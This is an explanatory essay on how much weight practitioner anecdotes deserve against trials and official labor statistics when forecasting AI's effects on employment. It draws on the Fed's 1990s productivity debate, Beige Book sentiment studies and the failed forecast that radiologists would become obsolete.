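# How much weight practitioner anecdotes deserve when forecasting AI's effects on work

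## What anecdotes, trials and labor statistics each measure

Evidence about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes work includes practitioner anecdotes, trials and aggregate data. A practitioner anecdote is a first-person report, by someone who does or manages the work, of what AI has changed there. In a trial, researchers give an AI tool to some workers and not to others. Aggregate data are statistics that cover a whole economy, industry or occupation, such as government counts of jobs, layoffs and output. Forecasters of AI's effects on employment must decide how far to trust the anecdotes when the aggregate data do not support them, which is the usual situation in late 2026.

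Much of what practitioners report is dramatic. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) relays statements by top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic that they have almost entirely automated their own coding. Employers cited AI when they laid off thousands of workers in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). Yet national unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official US jobs report. Employers did cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but one weak month isn't evidence about AI in particular.

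A more targeted comparison groups workers by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) describes a common measure that counts a task as exposed if AI can speed it up by 50 percent or more. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, uses a different measure to compare the most and least exposed fifths of US workers. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed and 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed.

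Some figures have started to change, though. In *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, Wilkins (2026) relays *Financial Times* reporting on an analysis by the financial researcher Eric Basmajian. He found that trend productivity growth in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) had risen from 2.2 percent to 5.0 percent since 2022. The newspaper warned that productivity can rise because firms employ fewer people, even if they produce little more. In *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*, Parker reports that employment in 18 highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. This gap of one percentage point is noticeable but much smaller than one would expect from the more alarming anecdotes.

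In an analysis for Brookings, a Washington research institute, the author argues that even "overwhelming anecdotes" about AI's current effect on the labor market deserve skepticism, as do the most robust research findings. Businesses have had large language models for only a short time, and lasting effects would probably take years to show up in employment or productivity data, as they did with earlier technologies. The models also change so quickly that a sound conclusion about this year's may not hold for next year's. If real effects take that long to appear, statistics that show little change are weak evidence that nothing is happening.

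Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same delay. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), she argued that businesses experiment and learn long before the results appear in aggregate productivity data, so policymakers who wait for that data will act late. She wanted officials to treat what firms tell them as a lead and check it against detailed data. Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, has also argued for considering anecdotes before the statistics change, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*. How much earlier this would let officials act depends on how long the delay is, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson doubts that it will be decades this time, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not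 anymore*.

### Who is speaking

The word "practitioner" covers people in very different positions. A worker who uses the tool knows in detail which tasks it speeds up and which it botches. When the worker puts a number on an effect, such as hours saved, that number is a self-report, whether given in conversation or in a survey. The worker cannot observe how long the same task would have taken without the tool, and does not always see the colleague who later has to correct the result. Brookings notes that workers, like employers, are under pressure to show that they are using AI, which is a reason to exaggerate. Workers also have a reason to keep quiet, since someone who admits that a day's work now takes a morning may get more work or lose colleagues.

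Managers who decide on staffing know things that individual workers don't, especially which posts they chose not to fill. According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and in hires that never happen than in layoffs. But managers can also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Brookings observes that a chief executive can more proudly blame layoffs on AI than admit to overhiring after the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service notes that employers may also play down AI's part to avoid resistance from their staff or proposals to tax the technology.

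Even a candid manager can miss job losses whose cause lies outside the firm, as a historical example from the Congressional Research Service shows. From 2004 through 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers the reason for each mass layoff, and they attributed only about 11,000 lost jobs a year to moving work abroad. Economists who later compared imports with employment, industry by industry, linked Chinese imports to the loss of about 76,000 US manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the employers' answers covered only large layoffs and only work that the firm itself had moved. They therefore left out jobs lost at a supplier whose customers had switched to imports. Similarly, a firm that loses business to a competitor with better AI may have automated nothing itself, so its manager may not attribute the resulting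 job losses to AI.

People who build AI tools work with models before release, so they learn earliest what the models can do, but they don't necessarily know much about other people's workplaces. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This is a forecast about other people's work, not a practitioner anecdote like a statement by Anthropic's engineers about their own coding. Builders have a reason to make large claims because they have a product to sell and investors to persuade. They also have some reason to stay quiet, since talk of job losses invites regulation.

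Displacement means losing a job or paid work because a technology now does it. People who lose work know exactly when it happened and how much income they lost, but they often have to guess why, because the employer or client need not give the true reason. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and between 3 and 4 percent were not sure, so there were at least as many doubtful cases as definite ones. It may also hurt less to blame AI than to blame one's own performance. Anecdotes about lost work also leave out people who were never hired because the job was never advertised.

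Motives like these determine how much a report should change a forecast. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If an executive would credit AI for layoffs whether or not AI caused them, the ratio is close to one, and a forecaster learns almost nothing from the claim. A software vendor's admission that its product saves customers no time is much better evidence, because few vendors would say so if it were false. The forecaster also needs a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases, such as how often an occupation shrank after experts had predicted its end.

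### What trials and official counts record

A randomized trial assigns AI use by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to AI. Individual workers lack this comparison. SIEPR describes a study in which researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya. The less skilled entrepreneurs had lower revenues and profits than similar ones without the assistant, apparently because they acted on generic advice that did not suit their businesses. An entrepreneur could hardly have discovered this from one firm's accounts, since a bad season has many possible causes.

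This clarity comes with a narrow scope. Most trials follow a modest number of people for hours or weeks as they do tasks the researchers picked. The results also go out of date quickly, because developers have often replaced the tested model by the time researchers have run the trial and written it up.

The official US count of jobs comes from a monthly survey in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks thousands of employers how many people they have on their payrolls. The Bureau publishes the results in less than a month, then revises them as late answers come in. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports that in the December 2026 release, the Bureau cut its September figure from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000 and its October figure from 165,000 to 144,000. An AI effect of 50,000 jobs a month would be hard to tell apart from revisions of that size. Once a year the Bureau also adjusts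 the whole series to match employers' unemployment insurance tax filings, which are slower but nearly complete. Fewer employers and households answer government surveys than in the past, and Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has turned to large technology companies for their own data.

*What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) goes through the federal sources one by one, and each has a gap that matters for AI.

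| Source | What it counts | How soon it appears | Later revision | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims | People who file for benefits | Weekly, within days | Small, a week later | Most freelancers; eligible people who never file |
| Online job postings | Advertised vacancies | Daily | Little | Jobs filled by referral; some adverts have no real job behind them |
| Household survey | People without a job who have looked for one in the past month | Monthly, within weeks | Small, once a year | People who have stopped looking; fine detail on occupations |
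| Payroll survey | Jobs, by industry | Monthly, within weeks | Often large | Occupations; the self-employed |
| Openings and turnover survey | Vacancies, hires and layoffs, by industry | Monthly, after more than a month | Moderate | Occupations |
| Linked wage records | Each worker's pay and employer over time | Quarterly, after four to six months | Small | Occupations; independent contractors |
| Occupational statistics | Jobs and wages, by occupation | Yearly, after six months to a year | Little | Quick changes, since each estimate pools three years of answers |
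| Output per hour | Production divided by hours worked | Quarterly, after more than a month | Sometimes large, for years afterwards | The quality of much office work |

The most timely job count therefore groups people by what their employer produces, while AI changes particular kinds of work that exist in many industries. Programmers at a bank, for example, are counted as finance workers. Freelancers barely appear in any of these sources until researchers can get their tax records a year or two later, so an anecdote may be the only early evidence about freelance work. None of the counts shows why employment changed. As Yank-Jacobs points out, a loss of 57,000 jobs in the technology sector does not mean that AI displaced 57,000 software developers.

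Output per hour would settle whether AI is making the economy more productive, but it is the hardest measure to interpret promptly. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify such structural changes in real time, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Williams* (2026), because a lasting rise looks at first like a temporary one. Before the official figures come out, economists estimate the current state of the economy with a nowcast, which can draw on anecdotes.

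### Why honest reports and correct statistics can disagree

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours of a forty-hour week drafting contracts, and an AI tool halves the time. She can truthfully say that she drafts twice as fast. That is her speed gain, or how much faster she does given tasks. Her value gain, or how much more valuable her work as a whole becomes, is much smaller. If she fills the five hours she saves with more of the same mix of work, her output rises by about a seventh, but if she spends them checking the tool's drafts, it does not rise at all. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* illustrates the distinction with radiology, where reading a scan is one task in a job that also includes checking the patient's history, judging urgency and signing the report. Firms face the same limit. Daly compares banks that automate steps in a loan application to a factory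 that replaces its steam motor with an electric one without rearranging the factory floor.

Whether higher productivity eliminates jobs depends largely on how much more of the product customers will buy. Tawil gives the example of four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Shoppers don't buy more groceries because the checkout has changed, so the store needs fewer people. Where demand grows as the price falls, employment can hold steady or rise. A SIEPR brief cites a finding that employment at firms adopting AI grew by 10 percent over the following two years, but AI may not have caused that growth, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI. A large Danish study in the same brief found that AI had rearranged workers' tasks without yet changing their employment, hours or earnings.

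Real job losses can also fail to show up in national totals. If Dixon's 3 percent held for the whole US labor force of roughly 170 million, about five million people would have lost a job to AI between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2026, or about 120,000 a month. The 3 percent rests on fewer than forty people's answers, so the true share could easily be 2 or 4 percent. By comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million people in November 2026 who had been out of work for less than five weeks. Five million people could truthfully report losing jobs to AI while the unemployment rate fell. National totals can obscure productivity gains too. Basmajian put the share of jobs affected at about 15 percent, and a rise of 2.8 points in that part of the economy adds only about 0.4 points to the whole.

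Finally, anecdotes are subject to selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people, tasks or stories observed differ from those not observed. In Dixon's survey, about 9 percent of workers credited AI with a promotion or advancement, three times as many as said they had lost a job to it, but layoffs are more newsworthy. People who try a tool and give it up as useless seldom write about it. Brookings also describes a "narrator's bias," in which researchers and journalists can easily see how exposed their own jobs are to AI, and this may affect how they describe everyone else's. Researchers also tend to study whatever the available data cover.

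For these reasons "was the anecdote true?" is too blunt a question to ask of any particular case. It is better to ask four narrower ones:

- **Direction:** did the thing rise or fall as the speaker said?
- **Size:** was the effect about as large as the speaker said?
- **Timing:** did it happen when the speaker said it would, and did the report come before the data?
- **Reach:** did it extend to the people, tasks and firms that the speaker, or those who repeated the story, took it to cover?

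An anecdote can correctly describe one worker's gain without showing how much others gained. SIEPR reports that when a call center gave its agents an AI assistant in stages, the number of issues resolved per hour rose by 30 percent among novice and less skilled agents and by 15 percent overall. The most skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. A novice who told a reporter that the assistant had made her almost a third more productive would have been right about the direction and size of the effect on her own work, but a reader who applied that figure to the whole call center would have overestimated the total gain by a factor of two.

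## Business anecdotes at the US central bank: the 1990s productivity boom and the Beige Book

In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that American workers' productivity was growing faster than official statistics showed. He based this largely on what business executives told him, and later data supported him. Kevin Warsh, the current chair, has used the episode in his arguments about AI. The Federal Reserve also regularly collects business anecdotes in a publication called the Beige Book, so economists can compare decades of them with how the economy performed.

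The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets a target for short-term interest rates. Productivity matters to that decision because a firm whose workers produce more per hour can pay them more without raising its prices. When productivity grows quickly, unemployment can fall further before inflation picks up.

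In mid-1996 unemployment was about 5.5 percent and falling. The Fed's staff economists thought inflation would tend to rise once unemployment dropped below a threshold between 5.5 and 6 percent. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), a substantial minority of the committee wanted to raise interest rates in the second half of that year. Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave its target at 5.25 percent. Unemployment fell to 4.7 percent by December 1997, and inflation excluding food and energy kept drifting down.

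### What executives told Greenspan

The Fed publishes word-for-word transcripts of the committee's meetings several years later. Anderson and Kliesen (2011) used them in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* to trace Greenspan's argument back to December 1992. That month, he told his colleagues about a breakfast with manufacturers, who had said their restructuring had only just begun. One of them, an old friend whose company used to sell electric motors to steel mills, told him the company now thought in terms of complete computer systems for running a factory.

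Greenspan's theory about these stories was that companies had gained little from years of buying computers because they lacked the software to use them well, and that this software had now arrived. He also offered a more ordinary explanation, that firms coming out of a recession can get more work from their existing staff and machines, but only until they have used up the slack. He said it would be a while before anyone could tell which explanation was right.

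The Fed's staff leaned toward the more mundane explanation. David Stockton, one of its senior economists, had reminded the committee a few months earlier that many people had expected a lasting improvement in productivity after the recession of the early 1980s and had been disappointed.

In December 1995 Greenspan called the productivity data "lousy", but he still presented his view as a hypothesis that might take five to ten years to confirm. By February 1997 he was telling colleagues flatly that the official figures were wrong.

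Besides anecdotes, Greenspan used wages and profits to judge productivity, as Anderson and Kliesen describe in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (2010). Growth in a firm's labor cost per unit of output roughly equals growth in hourly pay minus growth in output per hour. In 1998, pay at nonfinancial corporations rose by 4.0 percent and productivity by 3.8 percent, so labor cost per unit rose by only 0.2 percent. In early 1997, wages were rising, labor cost per unit was not, and profits were healthy, so Greenspan concluded that productivity must be growing about as fast as wages.

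### What the revisions changed

The official figures available in late 1996 pointed the other way. The St. Louis Fed compares the first published estimates of growth in output per hour with later, revised ones:

| | Year to third quarter of 1995 | Year to third quarter of 1996 | Both years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 3.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Revised data | 1.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% |

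The last column compounds growth over the two years and shows that the revisions barely changed the total. They moved much of the growth from the first year to the second, which turned a sharp slowdown into a speed-up. Greenspan was right about the direction of the change, which anyone forecasting from the first estimates would have gotten wrong.

The definition of output was part of what changed. Until October 1999, the statisticians who compile US gross domestic product (GDP) treated most business spending on software as a running cost rather than an investment, so it did not add to measured output. Counting it as investment raised measured output and made it grow faster in years when software spending was growing quickly. Greenspan had pointed to software seven years before this change, so his anecdotes helped him see something that the statistics did not yet count.

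Some later figures also changed more than once. In early 1998, the published data showed productivity at nonfinancial corporations growing by 3.2 percent over 1997, a percentage point faster than over 1996. By 2010, according to Anderson and Kliesen's earlier paper, the figures were 3.0 percent for 1997 and 3.9 percent for 1996. The data that first persuaded many skeptics therefore showed the improvement about a year too late.

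Other forecasters took much longer to recognize the acceleration in productivity, which economists now date to about 1995. Early in 1996, the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year through 2002. Private forecasters in a regular survey didn't raise their long-run estimate from 1.5 percent to around 2.5 percent until 2000, at least three years after Greenspan recognized the change.

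### The study of industry data

In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Lawrence Slifman and Carol Corrado, to examine the productivity figures industry by industry. They presented their results to the committee that September. Wessel (1996) reported in *Fed Study Bolsters Greenspan's Optimistic Outlook on Economy* that the official data implied many service businesses had become less efficient for years. Productivity had supposedly fallen by 1.5 percent a year among hotel workers and 1.8 percent among health workers.

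Slifman and Corrado looked most closely at partnerships, small unincorporated firms and nonprofit institutions, which produced about a quarter of all output outside farming. The data implied that productivity in these businesses had been falling since 1973, yet their profits had held up. The two economists thought it unlikely that firms could become less efficient for two decades without going bankrupt. They suspected that the government was overstating price increases in services, which would cause it to understate growth in output.

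They estimated that true productivity growth since 1973 might have been half a percentage point a year higher than the official 1.1 percent. The study gave Greenspan good reason to distrust the data, but it did not find that productivity was speeding up. Adding half a point to every year raises growth in 1976 as much as in 1996, so the trend stays the same. The study mattered for interest rates mainly because, if the government was overstating price increases, inflation was already lower than it looked and the Fed had less need to fight it.

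Critics had reasonable objections. Barry Bosworth, an economist at Brookings, doubted that the available data could show where productivity was rising quickly and where slowly. Other economists argued that errors in individual industries might cancel out. For example, when a factory hires an outside firm to clean its floors, the factory can look more productive and the service sector less productive, while the national total stays the same. Bosworth also said it was hard for anyone inside the Fed to argue against what Greenspan believed.

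Better support for the anecdotes came from studies of individual firms. Anderson and Kliesen's later paper describes work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who analyzed several hundred large companies from 1987 to 1991. They found that an extra dollar of computer equipment was associated with about 81 cents of extra output a year, or about 50 cents after allowing for depreciation. The companies were much like those whose executives had breakfast with Greenspan, so the study was weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Brynjolfsson and Hitt wrote their paper in 1993 and presented it at the Fed, among other places, but Anderson and Kliesen found that the committee very rarely discussed academic research of this kind.

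### Does 1996 prove that anecdotes work?

Business leaders had told the Fed much the same thing a decade earlier. In July 1984 Frank Morris, president of the Boston Fed, cited anecdotal evidence that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new equipment. The staff stuck to its forecast that productivity would grow by about 1.25 percent a year. Anderson and Kliesen report that growth over the 1980s averaged 1.4 percent, so the staff was nearly right and the executives were much too optimistic.

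In late 1986 Paul Volcker, Greenspan's predecessor at the Fed, teased a colleague by suggesting that more computers meant less productivity. The next year the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review for the *New York Times* that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Those statistics were roughly right for the rest of the 1980s, when computers had not yet raised productivity growth across the economy, though people now often quote Solow to suggest that AI's effects will eventually appear in the data.

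This makes the anecdotes of the 1990s weaker evidence than they look in hindsight. If executives expect great things from new equipment whether or not productivity is about to accelerate, their reports do little to show whether it will. Rising profits aren't conclusive either, because a committee member had already cited them as a sign of higher productivity in 1983. Inflation gave a better test in 1996 and 1997. The staff's view of the economy implied that inflation would rise as unemployment fell below 5.5 percent. It didn't, and the committee could see this month by month without waiting years for revised productivity data. Low inflation could have had other causes, such as cheap imports, but it didn't depend on the opinions of people who had just bought computers.

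Greenspan also made his call early. In March 1993 he told the committee that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected this was "basically real". Measured business productivity then fell for two quarters in a row, and the lasting acceleration began about two years later. He also later abandoned one of his explanations. In 1996 he thought inflation was low partly because workers feared losing their jobs to technology and so did not push for higher pay. By February 1999 he had dropped this idea, because pay was still not accelerating even though the fear had, if anything, eased.

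People remember 1996 and forget 1984 largely because Greenspan turned out to be right in 1996. This is a selection effect, and two episodes are too few to give a useful base rate. But the Fed also had reason not to simply trust its staff. From the late 1970s to 2004, the staff's forecasts of productivity growth were too low more often than too high, and they missed by more when they were too low.

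The interest rate decisions also offer less support for lower rates than people sometimes suppose. Greenspan used the productivity argument to resist an increase, and the committee did not cut. It raised its target by a quarter of a percentage point in March 1997, citing strong demand, and kept it there until financial crises abroad led it to cut in late 1998. Inflation was falling meanwhile, so the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) rose to around 3 percent in 1997.

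By 1999 most of the committee believed in the productivity boom, and many members saw it as a reason for higher interest rates. The staff explained that companies and households start to spend more as soon as they expect to be richer. Firms invest in the new technology and rising share prices lead shareholders to spend more, but the extra output arrives only gradually. In the meantime, demand exceeds supply and pushes prices up. The committee raised rates several times in 1999 and 2000, including by half a point in May 2000, even though Greenspan told members that month that there was no evidence of a real deterioration in inflation.

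Reports from business were especially upbeat in this period. In November 1999 committee members almost uniformly described strong productivity gains in their districts, and Greenspan argued that productivity growth had been getting faster since 1995. The staff raised its estimate of trend productivity growth from about 1 percent in 1997 to 3.5 percent in August 2000. A recession began the following March, and by December 2001 the staff had cut its estimate to about 2 percent for 2001 and 1.5 percent for 2002. The executives were mostly right that productivity was growing quickly, but their reports were a poor guide to how long the boom would last. The official data were no better a guide, since the staff reached its highest estimate largely in response to revised figures that looked unusually strong. In 2002 productivity then grew faster than the staff expected.

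### The argument returns with AI

Before he took office, Warsh argued that AI could help lower interest rates. His case resembles Greenspan's: if AI is making workers much more productive, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and a central bank that waits for official confirmation will keep rates too high for too long. The St. Louis Fed agrees that the 1990s may hold lessons for AI but says AI's effect on total productivity growth is still unclear.

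Conditions in late 2026 are much less favorable to this argument than they were in 1996. Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September (Ehsan, 2026, *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*), whereas underlying inflation was drifting down when Greenspan made his case. The Fed raised its interest rate in September to a range of 3.75 to 4.00 percent. It meets again on December 8 and 9 (trend.at, 2026, *Beige Book*) and may raise the rate further (Miller, 2026, *Midwest economy stagnant ahead of possible December Fed rate hike*). After subtracting inflation, the current rate is about 0.2 percent, compared with around 3 percent in 1997. The St. Louis Fed cautions against reading too much into such comparisons, because economists think the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy is lower now.

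The worry about demand has come back too. In a May 2026 talk, Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, discussed how AI has raised share prices, and his bank's article compares this to technology shares in 1999 and 2000. If investors spend the gains they expect from AI before AI has produced them, even a correct anecdote about future productivity can be a reason to raise interest rates.

Musalem does take anecdotes seriously. "Anecdotes become data," he said in October 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review, and added that turning points often appear in conversations before the statistics. Greenspan's record covers only one man at a few memorable moments, so it cannot show whether this is generally true, but the Beige Book allows a better test.

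### How the Beige Book collects anecdotes

The Fed publishes the Beige Book eight times a year, about two weeks before each of the committee's interest rate meetings. Each of the twelve Reserve Banks gathers comments from businesses and other contacts in its district and writes a report. The Cleveland Fed's *Fourth District Beige Book* (2026), for example, covers Ohio, western Pennsylvania, eastern Kentucky and the northern tip of West Virginia. One Reserve Bank then compiles a national summary. The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2025), published on November 26, used information the banks had collected by November 17. It includes a note that the comments come from outside contacts and do not represent the views of Fed officials.

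Before 1970, the Reserve Banks gave this information to the committee orally. From 1970 they wrote it down in a confidential document called the Red Book. The Fed made the document public in 1983 and renamed it the Beige Book, after the color of its new cover.

The Beige Book's fixed schedule removes one of the selection effects that make ordinary anecdotes hard to use. A newspaper prints a story about AI and jobs when somebody has a striking one to tell, but the Reserve Banks have to report eight times a year whether or not anything interesting has happened, so dull answers are published too. The schedule also holds when official statistics are late. In October 2025 a government shutdown delayed a major inflation report by more than a week, and the Beige Book came out on the day that report had been due.

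The contacts are also not a random sample of employers, and much of the information comes from people who run organizations rather than from people who work in them or have lost jobs there. The summaries use words such as "some", "several" and "modest", which make it hard to tell how large an effect is.

### Testing the Beige Book against growth and recessions

In *Do Anecdotes Matter?*, Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) scored how positive or negative each Beige Book sounded, using FinBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on financial text. They compared the score of the last Beige Book in each quarter with real GDP growth over 159 quarters, from the second quarter of 1980 to the end of 2019. They left the pandemic years out of the main analysis because the economy behaved so unusually then.

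Their basic equation was

growth this quarter = *a* + *b* × growth last quarter + *c* × sentiment this quarter + error.

*c* measures how much higher growth tends to be when sentiment is one unit higher. The equation includes last quarter's growth because a forecaster already has a fair idea of it and wants to know what the Beige Book adds. This version is a nowcast. To test forecasting, the researchers used the previous quarter's sentiment instead.

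They then added other information that forecasters have: an index of the tone of economic news, the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters, and the gap between the interest rates on ten-year and two-year government bonds, which often shrinks or turns negative before a recession. The table gives their estimates of *c*, with standard errors in brackets.

| What else is in the equation | Nowcast | Forecast one quarter ahead |
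|---|---|---|
| Past growth only | 3.4 (0.8) | 2.7 (0.9) |
| Also bond rates and news sentiment | 2.7 (0.9) | 1.6 (1.0), not significant |
| Also professional forecasts | 2.5 (1.0) | 1.5 (1.0), not significant |

The Beige Book helps predict growth in the current quarter. Even with the other variables in the equation, a report that scores 0.1 higher is associated with annualized growth about a quarter of a percentage point higher. For growth one quarter ahead, the Beige Book's estimated effect falls by almost half when the equation includes news sentiment and bond rates, and it is no longer clearly different from zero. Du and colleagues suggest that journalists and professional forecasters may look further ahead, or may already have read the Beige Book.

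They also write that equations with the Beige Book generally do better than those with the news index, but their results for growth do not support this. The nowcasting equation explains 23.3 percent of the variation in growth when it uses past growth and the Beige Book, and 23.7 percent when it uses past growth and news sentiment. The Beige Book does add some information beyond the news.

Du and colleagues also put their equation to a harder test, applying it to quarters from 2020 onward that they had not used to estimate it. Adding the Beige Book to the fullest version reduced the typical nowcasting error by between 5 and 11 percent, depending on the starting quarter. They ran twelve comparisons across three versions of the equation, and the improvement was statistically significant in only two, at the lenient 10 percent level. With only about twenty quarters of data, including the pandemic,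 even a useful indicator might have failed this test. Still, the gain in nowcasting is modest, and they found minimal evidence of any gain in forecasting growth.

The results for recessions are much stronger. When the researchers estimated the probability that the economy was in recession, the Beige Book was a better single predictor than bond rates, news sentiment or the professional forecasts. It remained significant when all of them were included, both for the current quarter and one quarter ahead. The estimated probability of a recession stays very low until the sentiment score drops below about −0.7, then climbs steeply. This makes sense if businesses are better at noticing a sudden drop in orders than at telling 2 percent growth from 3 percent. Du and colleagues also cite Burke and Nelson (2025), who found that reports from individual Reserve Banks help forecast national recessions.

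But the United States had only five recessions between 1980 and 2019, so the 159 quarters provide fewer than 159 independent tests. The equation also nearly raised false alarms in the early 1990s, 2003, 2012 and 2023, when bank failures, corporate scandals or the European debt crisis had made the reports more negative. Its estimated probability of a recession rose somewhat again at the end of 2025. A year later unemployment was lower and eight of the twelve districts reported growth, so that warning also looks mistaken.

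The same study compared the sentiment of each district's reports with that district's growth from 2002 to 2023. The two moved together, but a district's growth was more closely related to reports from the other eleven districts than to its own. After the researchers controlled for lasting differences between districts and for the national economy each year, a district's own report explained only about 3 percent of the remaining variation. The Beige Book is useful mostly because it pools many reports into a picture of the whole country. One district's anecdotes add little to that picture, and a single contact's story presumably adds less.

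These tests all concern the overall tone of the reports. None shows that contacts are right about the causes of a change, for example how much of a hiring slowdown is due to AI.

### What the Beige Book has reported about AI and hiring

Sutherland, in *A Beige Book Turning Point*, finds that in the Beige Book's early mentions of AI, in 2022 and 2023, contacts mostly described strong demand for AI-related services and some hiring of people with AI skills. During 2023, firms began to mention using AI and automation to cover repetitive work or jobs they could not fill.

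Job cuts linked to AI began to appear in the reports in the autumn of 2025. The reasons some employers gave for reducing headcount in the October issue included weaker demand, economic uncertainty and investment in AI, according to Ryser in *Beige Book Sees US Growth Muted Amid Stable Labor*. In November, some firms reported that AI had replaced entry-level positions or made existing workers productive enough to limit new hiring, according to a summary by investingLive (2025).

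The 2026 reports are mixed. In March, most firms turning to AI or other automation emphasized productivity, according to Newsquawk. The Federal Reserve's national summary for April (2026) reported that most districts indicated AI had not yet significantly affected overall staffing. Some of them added that higher productivity from AI had let many firms delay or reduce hiring. The July issue noted only that a few districts saw firms using AI more, to screen job applicants or to raise productivity, according to CFI.co's *AI and the US Workforce* (2026).

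The October 2026 issue reported that in five of the twelve districts, some firms that had become more productive through AI had left posts empty when people quit, put off hiring or expected to create fewer jobs. The issues of autumn 2025 and April 2026 had already carried similar reports from several districts, although Ehsan describes October's as the first time that AI had entered the Fed's reporting on jobs across a meaningful share of the country. Most districts in the October issue still described little or no net change in employment. The Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026) for that month has perhaps the clearest statement of the pattern, from information technology staffing firms that said AI was "not causing layoffs but was dampening the creation of new jobs."

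The Beige Book's anecdotes give a forecaster some guidance. Over a year of reports, contacts in different parts of the country have described the same mechanism, in which firms use AI to avoid hiring and seldom to dismiss people. This is consistent with weekly new claims for unemployment benefits, which stood at a low 197,000 in early October 2026. Claims would rise in a wave of layoffs, but they don't count the jobs that employers decided not to create, which the Beige Book's contacts can report.

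The reports are much less informative about the size of AI's effects. "Five of twelve districts" counts the districts where at least some firms reported an effect, and the count would be the same whether those firms had left fifty posts unfilled or fifty thousand. The number of mentions can also rise just because AI is in the news and the Reserve Banks ask about it more often. The contacts also can't easily separate AI from other reasons for caution, such as the weak demand that many of them reported in late 2025.

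The most recent Beige Book came out on November 25, 2026, and used information collected through November 16. According to economyxAI's *November 2026* (2026), eight districts added jobs and four held steady, but most hiring replaced people who had left, and many firms were hesitant to expand. This is close to the loss of 6,000 jobs in the November payroll survey, since both amount to almost no change in a country this size.

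## Radiologists and other occupations once forecast to disappear

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Hinton had pioneered deep learning, which trains layered networks on examples and underlies most of today's AI. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

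Hinton's statement, like Dario Amodei's forecast that entry-level office jobs would be lost, was an AI builder's judgment of other people's work rather than a practitioner anecdote. But enough time has passed to check what Hinton and others predicted in the 2010s, unlike most current forecasts.

### Hinton's forecast and what followed

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the argument seemed compelling. Deep learning's success with images had set off the AI boom of the 2010s, and reading a scan looked like another image recognition task. Two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected.

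Hinton also said that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", in a passage that a young physician later quoted in The New Republic. So he was assuming something about how many radiologists patients would need, as well as forecasting what software could do.

Medical opinion at the time was divided, as quotations in Michael Handel's 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics show. An article in a leading radiology journal warned that in a few years "there may be no specialty called radiology", while other writers expected AI to change radiologists' tasks without greatly reducing the number of radiologists. The physician in The New Republic, who was in college in 2016, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

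American Medical Association figures in Handel's review show 36,493 radiologists caring for patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 percent over the past decade. The number of physicians overall grew faster, by an average of almost 17 percent a decade from 2000 to 2019. Radiologists' share of all physicians peaked in 2010, well before hospitals had much AI, so AI probably didn't cause the decline in their share.

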